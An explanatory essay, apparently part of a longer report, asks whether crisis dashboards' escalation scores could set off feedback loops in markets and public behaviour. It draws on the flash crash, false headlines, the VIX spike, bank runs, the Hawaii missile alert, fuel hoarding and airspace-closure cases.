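In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from London, of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others see more selling pressure than there is. He admitted to the CFTC that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

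Sarao admitted manipulating the market on the day of the crash, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused it. They tested whether large orders far from the current price, the kind he placed, predict where the price goes next, and found little or no relationship. In their simulation, a large sale in a nervous market produced a crash, as the CFTC and SEC had proposed. They concede that a trading program designed to look for such distant orders might have reacted to his, and that nobody can rule this out without seeing the programs.

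Aldrich and colleagues also found that when the crash began, traders started to receive late reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have stopped buying because they could no longer trust the prices they saw, or the rush of trading may itself have delayed the reports. Aldrich and colleagues call the evidence tentative, but the labels changed shortly after the five-second pause, so the pause may deserve less credit for the recovery.

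In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen point to a different weakness. Normally, traders who spot a lower price in one market buy there and sell in another, which keeps the two prices in line and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in others. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this trading broke down around the crash. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were the first to crash.

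These explanations can all be partly true. Researchers have data on every order, time-stamped to the millisecond, and still disagree about which event set off the others. A rise in oil prices after a rise in StrikeRadar's score, with the timing known only to the nearest half hour, is far weaker evidence of cause than that data.

### The hacked Associated Press post

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to the president. The S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by about 1%, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. AP (2013) denied the report at 1:12. Prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. The account stayed up for about 15 minutes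 and had some 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

How the post led to the trades is less certain than how far the market fell. Many commentators blamed programs that read the news and trade on it within a fraction of a second. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) quotes the media scholar Tero Karppi, who warned of "unpredictable consequences" when computers act on what spreads on Twitter faster than people can respond. But *Last week's fake AP tweet should not hurt high frequency trading's reputation* (Gravrand, 2013) quotes Zeid Barakat, whose firm used high-speed programs to trade on news and who had not traded on the "anomalous" post. The false message never appeared on AP's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so anyone who checked the wire had reason to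 doubt it. People could also have read the post and sold within the three minutes.

Crude oil fell on the false report and then rose again. StrikeRadar's oil signal, which ignores falls, would have missed this alarm.

### The false tariff pause

On 7 April 2025, markets were falling because of President Trump's new import tariffs. In an interview that morning, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett made a comment that somebody misread as a sign that Trump was considering a 90-day pause. Euronews (2025) traced the claim to "Hammer Capital", an X account with 800 followers, which posted it about two hours after the interview. According to Michigan Public (2025), "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated it about a minute after an earlier post.

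A presenter on the business channel CNBC read out the claim at about 10:15 a.m. By 10:18 the channel was showing it in a banner because an employee wrongly thought colleagues had confirmed it. Reuters sent it to its clients at 10:20, citing CNBC. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* gives these times. PolitiFact found that the White House denied the claim, Reuters withdrew its story, and CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes.

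Michigan Public, citing Dow Jones Market Data, reported that the value of shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. That is nearly 18 times the loss in 2013, though the two figures cover different sets of shares. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) described an 8% swing in about half an hour. Shares had been falling for days, so many investors were waiting for a reason to buy.

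The swing was largely over by the time the banner appeared. CNBC's spokeswoman said that the channel aired the claim "as we were chasing the news of the market moves". Journalists looking for an explanation of the rise in prices found the rumour that had helped to cause it, and they broadcast that rumour to more investors. This feedback loop from price to headline and back to price took minutes.

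The false claim would also get past a monitor that relies on counting sources, because by 10:20 it was on X, CNBC and Reuters, and all three versions came from one misreading. World Monitor requires corroboration for a breaking alert, but that rule would help only if the site also checked where each outlet got the story.

Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs, with China excluded. The false headline may have helped bring this about by showing the White House how much investors wanted a pause. But it might have been only an early guess at something that was going to happen anyway, since investors had already been asking for a pause, the tariffs were doing visible damage, and Trump himself pointed to nervousness in the bond market.

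The White House could disprove both false headlines within minutes by saying that the president was unhurt, or that he was not considering a pause. Nobody can disprove an 80% chance of war that quickly, and an official denial would be less convincing because a government planning a strike would also have reason to issue one. An alarming score might therefore move prices less than a false report of an explosion, but for longer.

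### The VIX on 5 August 2024

The VIX is the closest thing financial markets have to an escalation score. It measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next 30 days, and journalists call it the "fear gauge". The figure is annualized, so dividing it by the square root of 12 gives the expected size of a typical monthly move. For example, a VIX of 24 means a move of about 7%.

The VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, closed at 23.4 on Friday 2 August 2024. On Monday, after weak American employment figures and a rise in Japanese interest rates, it went above 65 before the New York Stock Exchange opened, a level last seen in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. It closed that day at 38.6, and the S&P 500 lost 3%. Taken literally, these levels imply that investors expected the S&P 500 to move 19% in a month at the VIX's peak and 11% at its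 close.

Most of the difference came from the way the exchange calculates the index. The exchange works from options, contracts that pay out if the S&P 500 passes a given level, called the strike. People pay more for them when they expect large swings. Leaving out a small correction, the formula is:

(VIX ÷ 100)² = (2 ÷ T) × sum of (gap between strikes ÷ strike²) × option price

T is the time until the options expire, in years. The option price in the formula is the midpoint between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept, not the price of a trade.

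Suppose a buyer offers $1.00 for an option and a dealer asks $1.40, so the midpoint is $1.20. Before the market opens, the dealer becomes unsure what the option is worth and raises the asking price to $5.00. The midpoint jumps to $3.00, although no one has bought anything and the buyer still offers $1.00. If the midpoint of every option rose by the same factor of 2.5, the VIX would rise by the square root of that, 1.58, from 23.4 to 37.

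Karamfil Todorov and Grigory Vilkov analysed the spike in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They found that much of it came from this widening of quotes, especially on thinly traded options that pay out only after a very large fall in the index. VIX futures, which people were actually buying and selling, rose much less. Investors were frightened that morning, so the VIX moved in the right direction, but it greatly overstated their fear.

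War contracts have the same weakness because few people trade them at quiet hours. Polymarket also displays the midpoint between offers to buy and sell, though it limits the error by switching to the price of the last trade if the gap is wider than ten cents.

The clearest case of a published fear score driving itself up is the VIX on 5 February 2018, when it rose from 17 to 37 in a day. Some funds had promised investors the opposite of the daily change in VIX futures, so when the futures rose, the funds had to buy them before the end of the day. Their buying raised the price, which forced them to buy more. One of these funds lost over 90% of its value. This loop required contracts that obliged people to trade on the score, an obligation that readers of a war dashboard don't have but that investors in a contract tied to an escalation score might.

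### The branching ratio

Loop gain is hard to observe, but physicists who study markets have tried to estimate something close to it, the branching ratio, from the timing of price changes alone. The branching ratio is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. When it is below 1, it is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. At a ratio of 0.7, seven in ten price changes are reactions to other price changes, and the other three have outside causes, such as news.

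The usual tool is a Hawkes process, a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971 and that others later applied to earthquakes and their aftershocks:

Rate of events now = background rate + sum of the fading effects of all past events

Each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, and the branching ratio, n, is the average number of extra events it triggers directly. Those events trigger others, so the overall rate is the background rate ÷ (1 − n), the same formula as for a lasting shock in a feedback loop. If outside news causes 10 price changes a minute, there will be about 14 a minute in total at a ratio of 0.3, 33 at 0.7 and 200 at 0.95.

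Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied the model to the E-mini in 2012. Their estimate of the ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards, which suggested that automated trading had made the market react much more to itself. The ratio also rose during the flash crash, but not during a large fall nine days earlier that followed a cut in Greece's credit rating. If that result held up, regulators could use the ratio to tell whether a market was reacting to news or to itself.

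Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disputed the trend in 2013. They found that the effect of a price change fades very slowly, with some reactions coming hours or even days later, so estimates based on short stretches of data miss them. When they included these late reactions, the ratio was close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. On this account, markets had always been near the point where a shock never dies out, and computers had only made the reactions faster.

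Filimonov and Sornette replied that an estimated ratio near 1 can be wrong. If events are unrelated but their background rate changes, say from a quiet morning to a busy afternoon, the model can count the busy period as a chain reaction and give a ratio near 1 when the true value is 0. The disagreement matters in practice because a shock grows about threefold at a ratio of 0.7 and without limit at 1.

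Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, proposes applying the method to news about crises. His observatory would track the volume and emotional tone of coverage in several languages and measure how much of it persists after the event that prompted it has faded. Coverage that feeds on itself would suggest that a small shock could set off a large reaction. The observatory would show which kinds of shock could spread and by what route, rather than give a single probability.

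Sornette also warns that a loop whose gain looks safe can still amplify a shock temporarily, which he calls transient amplification. Suppose that each alarming headline prompts five panicky trades, and each trade prompts a tenth of a headline on average. The gain over a full round trip is only 0.5, so the alarm dies out. But ten false headlines still cause 50 trades at once and 100 in all, which may be enough to trigger something else, such as a government statement.

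No estimates support the proposal yet. Sornette's discussion of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz describes what a well-designed observatory would have found, but does not calculate a branching ratio from the coverage. News may also be a harder case than the E-mini. Coverage follows the working day, and real events in a war cluster because one strike leads to another. A model fitted only to headlines would count coverage of the second strike as an echo of coverage of the first. A high ratio would show that coverage was prompting more coverage, not that it was changing the war.

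Sornette suggests that a large news organisation, such as Al Jazeera or the BBC, should run the observatory. StrikeRadar takes headlines from both, so if either ran the observatory and reported its warnings about Iran, the site could count those reports as new evidence of danger.

### Do trading halts work?

The five-second pause of 2010 is the best example in favor of trading halts. Prices had been falling for minutes and began to recover almost as soon as it ended. CME Group credits the pause with giving people time to place orders to buy. Aldrich and colleagues were unsure of its effect because of the late price reports, but said it may have been necessary for the recovery, though not sufficient. Because several things changed within seconds that afternoon, this one case can't settle whether trading halts work.

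American share markets now stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Neither false headline would have triggered these halts, because the fall in 2013 was about 1% and the move in April 2025 was mainly a rise. In both cases a correction from a trusted source reversed the move.

Halts can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent. If investors expect trading to stop at a 7% fall, those who may need cash have a reason to sell at 5% or 6%, while they still can. Their selling makes the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, presents a model in which the prospect of a halt makes prices swing more as they approach the threshold.

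On the first trading day of 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Three days later the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. The limits were so close together that once the market reached the first, investors had good reason to sell before it reached the second. But Chinese shares were under heavy pressure anyway, so some of the selling would have happened without the rule.

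In the United States, by contrast, the 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, and an industry working group that reviewed the episodes found no significant magnet effect. A wide gap between the first two thresholds gives investors less reason to fear being locked in. On balance, halts seem worth having for very fast falls not driven by news, provided the thresholds are far apart and related markets stop together, which did not happen in 2010.

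A crisis monitor could copy the idea by freezing its score for an hour after a sudden jump while a person checks the data. The freeze would have to be unannounced, because a notice would itself alarm people. StrikeRadar's labels could also produce a magnet effect if people who expect others to react to "War Window" act a point or two before the display reaches it.

### From headlines to war dashboards

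Traders in 2013 and 2025 reacted to false news reports, so extending these cases to the scores on war dashboards is an inference. There are reasons to expect a weaker effect from the scores. Those reports spread through outlets that investors already trusted, such as AP and CNBC. Professional traders also receive the headlines that feed a dashboard before the dashboard has processed them. The 2013 plunge took three minutes, whereas StrikeRadar updates every thirty minutes, and its smoothing limits the rise in the displayed score to 11 points per update.

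Alerts are a more plausible route. World Monitor can send a breaking alert directly to another company's software, and a false alert that reached a trading program this way would be more like the AP post than like a slowly rising score. Because a dashboard is public, traders who don't believe it could also react to it.

StrikeRadar updates its score every half hour, so a researcher could test whether the site moves oil prices by comparing the price of Brent crude in the five minutes before and after each update, separating large rises in the score from small ones. News that raises the score can arrive at any moment in the half hour before an update, so it would already have been out for a quarter of an hour on average. If oil tended to jump just after the site showed a large rise, the site would therefore be a likely cause. The researcher would have to exclude times when governments publish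 economic data, which often fall on the hour or half hour. The test would miss slower effects, such as a trader seeing the score at breakfast and buying oil at noon.

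## Bank runs, hoarding and false missile alerts

Investors who ignored the false headlines of 2013 and 2025 lost little, because prices soon returned to roughly their earlier levels. But a bank customer who ignores a false rumour can lose a great deal, because other customers may empty the bank before it can disprove the rumour. Economists have therefore used bank runs to work out when an expectation can make itself come true.

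### Why a run can be rational

A bank makes loans that last for years but lets customers withdraw their deposits at any time. If too many withdraw at once, the bank has to sell those loans early, for less than they would eventually have been worth. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that this mismatch alone can make a sound bank fail.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates the model with 100 people who each deposit $1. The bank's investment returns $2 for every dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank sells after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and expects to pay $1.81 to those who wait for two.

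If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of its investments to pay them. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people $1.81 each. If more people withdraw, less is left for those who wait.

| People who withdraw early | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

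The bank pays people in the order they arrive, so 78 people can collect the full $1.28 before the money runs out. A depositor who expects 56 withdrawals or fewer should wait, and one who expects 57 or more should hurry to the bank. Either expectation comes true if everybody shares it, even though the bank's investments are the same in both cases.

Small doubts don't start a run, because a depositor who expects 30 people to withdraw instead of 25 still does better by waiting. Diamond concludes that a run needs a public signal, such as a newspaper story, and that the story could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong. He adds that it makes sense for a bank to have a large lobby, so that passers-by don't see a queue in the street.

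A bank can prevent a run by announcing in advance that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask to withdraw early. Everyone else then knows they will get $1.81 each if they wait, so they have no reason to hurry. But a bank rarely knows how many customers will really need cash. If 30 do, five can't get their money in time. Government deposit insurance avoids this problem because a government can raise taxes to keep its promise. In the simplest version of the model, the insurance costs nothing because depositors who trust it don't run.

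### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold securities and planned to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* on the failure, customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later the US government guaranteed all its deposits.

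Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called the run on Silicon Valley Bank "the first Twitter fueled bank run". Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tested the idea on other American banks. They collected 5.4 million posts that mentioned a bank by its stock symbol, and ranked the banks by how much people had discussed them before the run, so that the run could not have affected the ranking. Hourly deposit figures weren't available, so they measured the severity of the run by the fall in each bank's share price, and used deposits over the whole quarter as a check.

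In the version revised in August 2025, banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their market value during the run. They also lost more deposits if they already had weaknesses such as a large share of uninsured deposits. Hour by hour, heavy posting about a bank over the previous four hours predicted a further fall in its share price.

The results changed between versions. In their June 2023 draft, Cookson and colleagues put the extra loss at 6.6 points and found that negative posts drove share prices down within minutes. The revision finds that negative posts don't amplify the risk of a run, which depends instead on how much attention a bank gets and how widely people share the posts. If this is right, a crisis monitor's audience may matter more than how alarming its score is. But share prices are an imperfect measure of a run, and the banks that people discuss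 on Twitter may have customers who are quicker to leave for other reasons.

*Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) supports the same conclusion with data on American banks from the calmer years of 2009 to 2022. When a bank's profits fell, it tended to lose non-core deposits, which are mostly large or brokered sums that their owners move readily. This response was 74% stronger in the third of banks most discussed on Twitter than in the least discussed third. Twitter attention made no difference when profits were better than normal, or to core deposits, which insurance mostly covers. Attention increased the response to bad news, much as a higher loop gain would, but did not set off withdrawals by itself.

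Twitter doubled the maximum length of a post in November 2017, which provided a partial experiment. Banks that had received little discussion on the site then received more, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to poor results.

### Uninsured deposits and connected customers

Silicon Valley Bank had real problems. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers for removing protections against rising interest rates, and its own supervisors for moving too slowly. American interest rates had risen from almost zero to more than 4.5% in a year, which reduced the market value of banks' long-term bonds and loans.

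Silicon Valley Bank's unrecognised losses don't explain why it failed when most other banks survived. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* that about 500 banks had larger ones. Silicon Valley Bank stood out because 92.5% of its deposits were uninsured, and only 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured money.

Jiang and colleagues also note that 62% of the bank's assets were cash or securities that it could sell quickly, so the classic model of a forced sale does not fit well. They propose a variant in which the assets are easy to sell but have lost value. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 and holds bonds now worth $90. The bonds earn 5% a year and the depositors accept 1%. If everyone stays, the bank can repay them all within three years. If everyone leaves today, the last to ask lose $10 between them. It is therefore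 still rational for depositors to run if they expect others to.

Jonathan Rose's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023) compares the recent runs with the worst earlier ones.

| Bank | Year | Share of deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
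| Wachovia | 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more due the next day | 1 day |
| Signature Bank | 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more due the next day | 1 day |
| First Republic | 2023 | 32% | 57% | 7–14 days |

Rose doubts that technology explains most of the difference in speed. Large companies could already move money electronically in the late 1970s, and they made most of the withdrawals in each of these runs. In 1984, Continental Illinois's lobby stayed calm while orders to transfer money poured into its wire room. Smartphones may have saved smaller depositors a few hours, or a day or two.

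He thinks the biggest change from the past was the customers themselves. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were start-ups that shared the same investors, and those investors advised them to withdraw. Signature's run consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 runs that month and found that a few large depositors drove them. Many equally weak banks had no run, and the banks that did were disproportionately those with publicly traded shares, whose falling prices every depositor can see. Cipriani and colleagues read this as a sign of coordination through public signals.

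Twitter therefore probably sped up a run that bad investments and uninsured deposits had made possible. There is also little historical evidence that a false alarm alone can destroy a healthy bank. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to find 3,984 runs in American newspapers from 1863 to 1934. Runs on the weakest tenth of banks ended in failure 59% of the time, while runs on the strongest tenth seldom did. Of 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion, only 11% ended in failure, and the banks that failed were already weak or fraudulent.

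That last figure may be too low, because a reporter is more likely to call a rumour false if the bank survived. The surviving banks also had time to raise capital, borrow from other banks or suspend withdrawals while an examiner checked their books. A bank that loses a quarter of its deposits in a day has much less time.

### The Hawaii missile alert

Bank runs are unusual because other people's fear alone can harm a depositor, whereas a missile is equally dangerous however many people fear it. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, after a year of North Korean missile tests, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones and television stations a warning that began "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII". The agency told people to take shelter and added that this was not a drill.

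Officials knew almost at once that there was no missile. The governor learned of the mistake at 8:09, and by 8:10 the US military's Pacific Command had confirmed that there had been no launch. According to MPR News (2018), the agency posted a denial on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20, the governor shared it at 8:24 after a delay he attributed to not knowing his Twitter password, and phones did not receive a correction until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

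The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American alert system, investigated. According to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the employee who sent the alert missed or misunderstood the instructions saying it was an exercise, and thought the threat was real. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency did not require a second person to confirm an alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* describes 38 minutes of "confusion, fear and uncertainty". Many 911 calls did not connect, according to the NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. Three days after the Hawaii alert, the Japanese broadcaster NHK sent a similar false warning and corrected it within minutes.

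Testifying for the FCC, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the alert had caused "widespread panic". Research on tweets found a more mixed response. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after. During the alert, people expressed fear, but they also passed the warning on, tried to make sense of it and asked whether it was genuine. Afterwards, many were angry, distrusted the authorities or complained that they hadn't known what to do.

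Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver measured anxiety in 1.2 million tweets from about 14,800 users in Hawaii. Anxious language rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes during the alert and stayed high after the correction. People who had seemed calm before the alert settled at a slightly higher level of anxiety afterward, while those who had seemed most anxious settled at a lower one. Both studies cover only people who were tweeting, so they leave out anyone who was seeking shelter instead of posting.

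The alert did not start a feedback loop between the United States and North Korea, because the officers who would have responded to an attack had their own sensors. A government that relied on public warnings would have been in more danger of responding to a false alarm.

### What "public panic" means

Sociologists have interviewed survivors of fires, bombings and storms since the 1950s and have found little mass panic. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, defined panic as a loss of self-control followed by flight without regard for other people. He concluded that it is rare and needs particular conditions. People may panic when they think their way out is closing and nobody will help them. They seldom panic if they have a clear escape route or think there is no escape.

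John Drury and colleagues interviewed survivors of the July 2005 London bombings and found that strangers commonly helped one another and selfish behaviour was rare. Interviews could understate panic, because survivors have reason to describe themselves kindly and the dead can't be interviewed. But the pattern holds across many kinds of disaster, including the largely orderly evacuation of the World Trade Center in 2001.

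"Public panic" therefore poorly describes the likely effect of an alarming score. The phrase usually means that people felt afraid or bought more than normal, and both can be sensible. Using it can also do harm, because officials who expect the public to stampede may hold back a warning. People who learn of a danger late have fewer ways to escape, and that is when Quarantelli expected real panic.

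### Hoarding without greed

Fuel shortages show how ordinary behaviour can produce what looks like panic. Suppose a town has 10,000 cars with 50-litre tanks that are half full on average, and its petrol stations hold 150,000 litres, enough for five normal days. If every driver tries to fill up on the same afternoon, they will want 250,000 litres. The stations will run dry even though nobody has bought more than one tankful and no delivery has failed.

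In September 2021, reports that BP would close a few stations for lack of lorry drivers set off a rush for fuel in parts of Britain. Within days, retailers said that between 50% and 90% of pumps were dry in some areas, although refineries still had plenty of fuel. Earlier, in March 2012, a government minister advised drivers to keep some petrol in a can at home in case tanker drivers went on strike. Petrol sales more than doubled, and the strike never took place.

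Records of food purchases support the idea that many small decisions matter more than a few greedy ones. Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith studied what British households bought just before the first Covid-19 lockdown in 2020. Demand for food staples and household supplies jumped mainly because more households than usual bought them, while the amount each bought per trip rose only slightly. Purchase limits per customer would therefore have done little to keep shelves full. Similarly, a petrol station that limits each driver to 30 litres won't stop a rush in which the average driver wants 25.

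Michael Keane and Timothy Neal used Google searches to build a daily index of panic buying in 54 countries in early 2020. Announcements of limits on movement set off sharp increases, which mostly faded within a week to ten days, perhaps because people's cupboards were full. In *Anxiety and Panic Buying Behaviour during COVID-19 Pandemic*, Leung, Chung and colleagues (2021) drew on 255,171 tweets about toilet paper, analysed 500 of them in detail, and listed a "snowball effect" among the phenomena they studied. Tweets are weaker evidence of panic buying than till receipts, because people who aren't hoarding also joke and complain about shortages.

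The 2026 Iran war is harder to interpret because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz actually cut the supply of oil, so drivers had good reason to fill up whether or not they had seen a dashboard.

### When people stop listening

An alarming score can also get too little reaction, because people may ignore a true warning after many false ones. The best measurements of this effect come from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the rate varies between areas. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes caused 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries than otherwise expected where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

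Surveys of behaviour give conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although they couldn't say accurately how many false alarms their county had. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents overestimated the accuracy of the warnings. The effect on deaths could have causes other than disbelief, such as poorer housing or tornadoes that are harder to forecast in some areas.

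How many false alarms people should accept depends on how much of a burden responding is. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour. For a family in Tehran, leaving the city may mean losing wages and paying for somewhere to stay. If leaving does them a twentieth of the harm that staying through an attack would, leaving is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%, even though up to 19 in 20 departures would be unnecessary. Few people could keep leaving that often. The false alarm of 15 January 2026 came only six weeks before the real attack.

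People may respond better to warnings that include a probability. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not make the volunteers follow the advice significantly more often, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast did, and it also improved their decisions. This favours monitors that publish a percentage over those with an alarm that is either on or off, provided the percentage is a real probability, which StrikeRadar's is not.

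Repeated danger can dull people's reactions even when the warnings are true. Over 11 months, *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* compared the emotional language of news articles with that of the people who shared them. The link between frightening articles and anxious tweets weakened as the American death toll rose. The study relied on software that counts anxious words and on a small sample of tweets, so it can't show whether people took fewer precautions.

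This fatigue lowers the loop gain, because each high score changes behaviour less than the one before. A monitor that people have learned to ignore is unlikely to cause a war or a run on petrol, but it also will not get people to shelter when the danger is real.

### Queues, stocks and scores

Whether an escalation score could set off something like a bank run depends on which features of a run are present.

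| Feature | Bank run | Rush for fuel | Missile alert | Escalation score by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stock that others can use up | Cash | Fuel in the station | Rarely, unless shelters fill | None |
| Latecomers lose because others came first | Yes | Yes, until the next delivery | Rarely | No |
| People see others acting | Queues, messages, share prices | Queues | A little | Chatrooms and betting odds |
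| Nearly everyone sees the same signal | Sometimes | Often | Yes | Only if the press reports it |

There can't be a run on StrikeRadar's score, because visitors don't use it up by reading it. But the score can set off a run on something with a limited stock, such as petrol or uninsured deposits in a bank near the war, as the newspaper story does in Diamond's example.

Watching others withdraw their money turns private worry into a bank run, but dashboards rarely show what other people are withdrawing or buying. GasBuddy, an app that maps petrol prices, came close to doing so during the American fuel shortage of May 2021, after hackers had forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut down. It published the share of stations without fuel in each state, and briefly became the most downloaded app on Apple's American store. Such a map could ease a shortage by sending drivers to stations that still have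 petrol, or worsen it by persuading everyone else to fill up at once, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Even a severe rush for fuel would have little direct effect on the next escalation score. If ten million drivers each bought an extra 25 litres, they would take about 1.6 million barrels, roughly 1.5% of the world's daily oil use. That is unlikely to move the Brent crude price enough to raise StrikeRadar's oil signal much. A queue outside a petrol station in Haifa would not normally raise the site's headline signals either.

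## Airspace closures

Airlines that cancel flights over Iran directly affect StrikeRadar's score, because the site counts the airliners there and gives that count about a quarter of the weight, whereas drivers queuing for petrol in Haifa hardly affect it. Aviation is therefore one of the most direct ways for public alarm to feed back into a score. Caution in aviation is also often right, because people rarely survive when a missile hits an airliner.

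### Who can close the sky

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty governing international aviation, each state controls the airspace above its territory and may close it for military need or public safety. Neither other states nor the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, can close it. Foreign regulators can only instruct their own airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bans American airlines from some areas. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes non-binding Conflict Zone Information Bulletins, which recommend that airlines avoid an area.

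States announce closures in NOTAMs, short coded notices that pilots check before a flight. A NOTAM can close a whole country's airspace or only the part below a certain height. Airlines can also choose to avoid open airspace.

Insurers also influence whether airlines fly, though less visibly. Companies that lease out aircraft require airlines to buy separate cover for war risks, which insurers can usually cancel at short notice. In February 2022, after the United States warned publicly that Russia could invade Ukraine at any time, insurers began to withdraw this cover. The Dutch airline KLM stopped flying to Ukraine on 12 February. A leasing company refused to let a Ukrainian airliner returning from Madeira enter Ukraine, so it landed in Moldova. Ukraine's government set aside about $590 million to guarantee insurance. Partly because of the US warning, which proved correct, flights were already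 declining 12 days before the invasion.

No treaty specifies how much evidence a closure needs. Under ICAO's manual on conflict zones, states and airlines should consider who has weapons that can reach an airliner, whether they might fire on one deliberately or by mistake, and how bad the result would be. Because a shootdown is so bad, even a small chance of one can justify closure. Suppose that 160 airliners cross an area each day, that a detour costs $8,000 per flight, and that a regulator values an airliner with 300 people on board at $3 billion. Closing the area costs $1.28 million a day, which is worthwhile if the chance of a shootdown that day is above about 1 in 2,300. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so officials have to infer it from the presence of missiles and nervous launch crews.

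A state deciding whether to close its airspace also has reasons to wait. If it closes the airspace, it loses the fees that airlines pay to fly over and admits that it has lost control there, while many of the people at risk are foreigners.

### MH17 and PS752

On 17 July 2014 a Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Three days earlier Ukraine had closed the airspace there up to 32,000 feet, but MH17 was flying at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash, counted at least 16 military aircraft shot down in the area over the preceding months and concluded that Ukraine had had enough reason to close the airspace completely. Airlines had generally assumed that open airspace was safe, and 160 airliners crossed the region on the day of the crash before the full closure.

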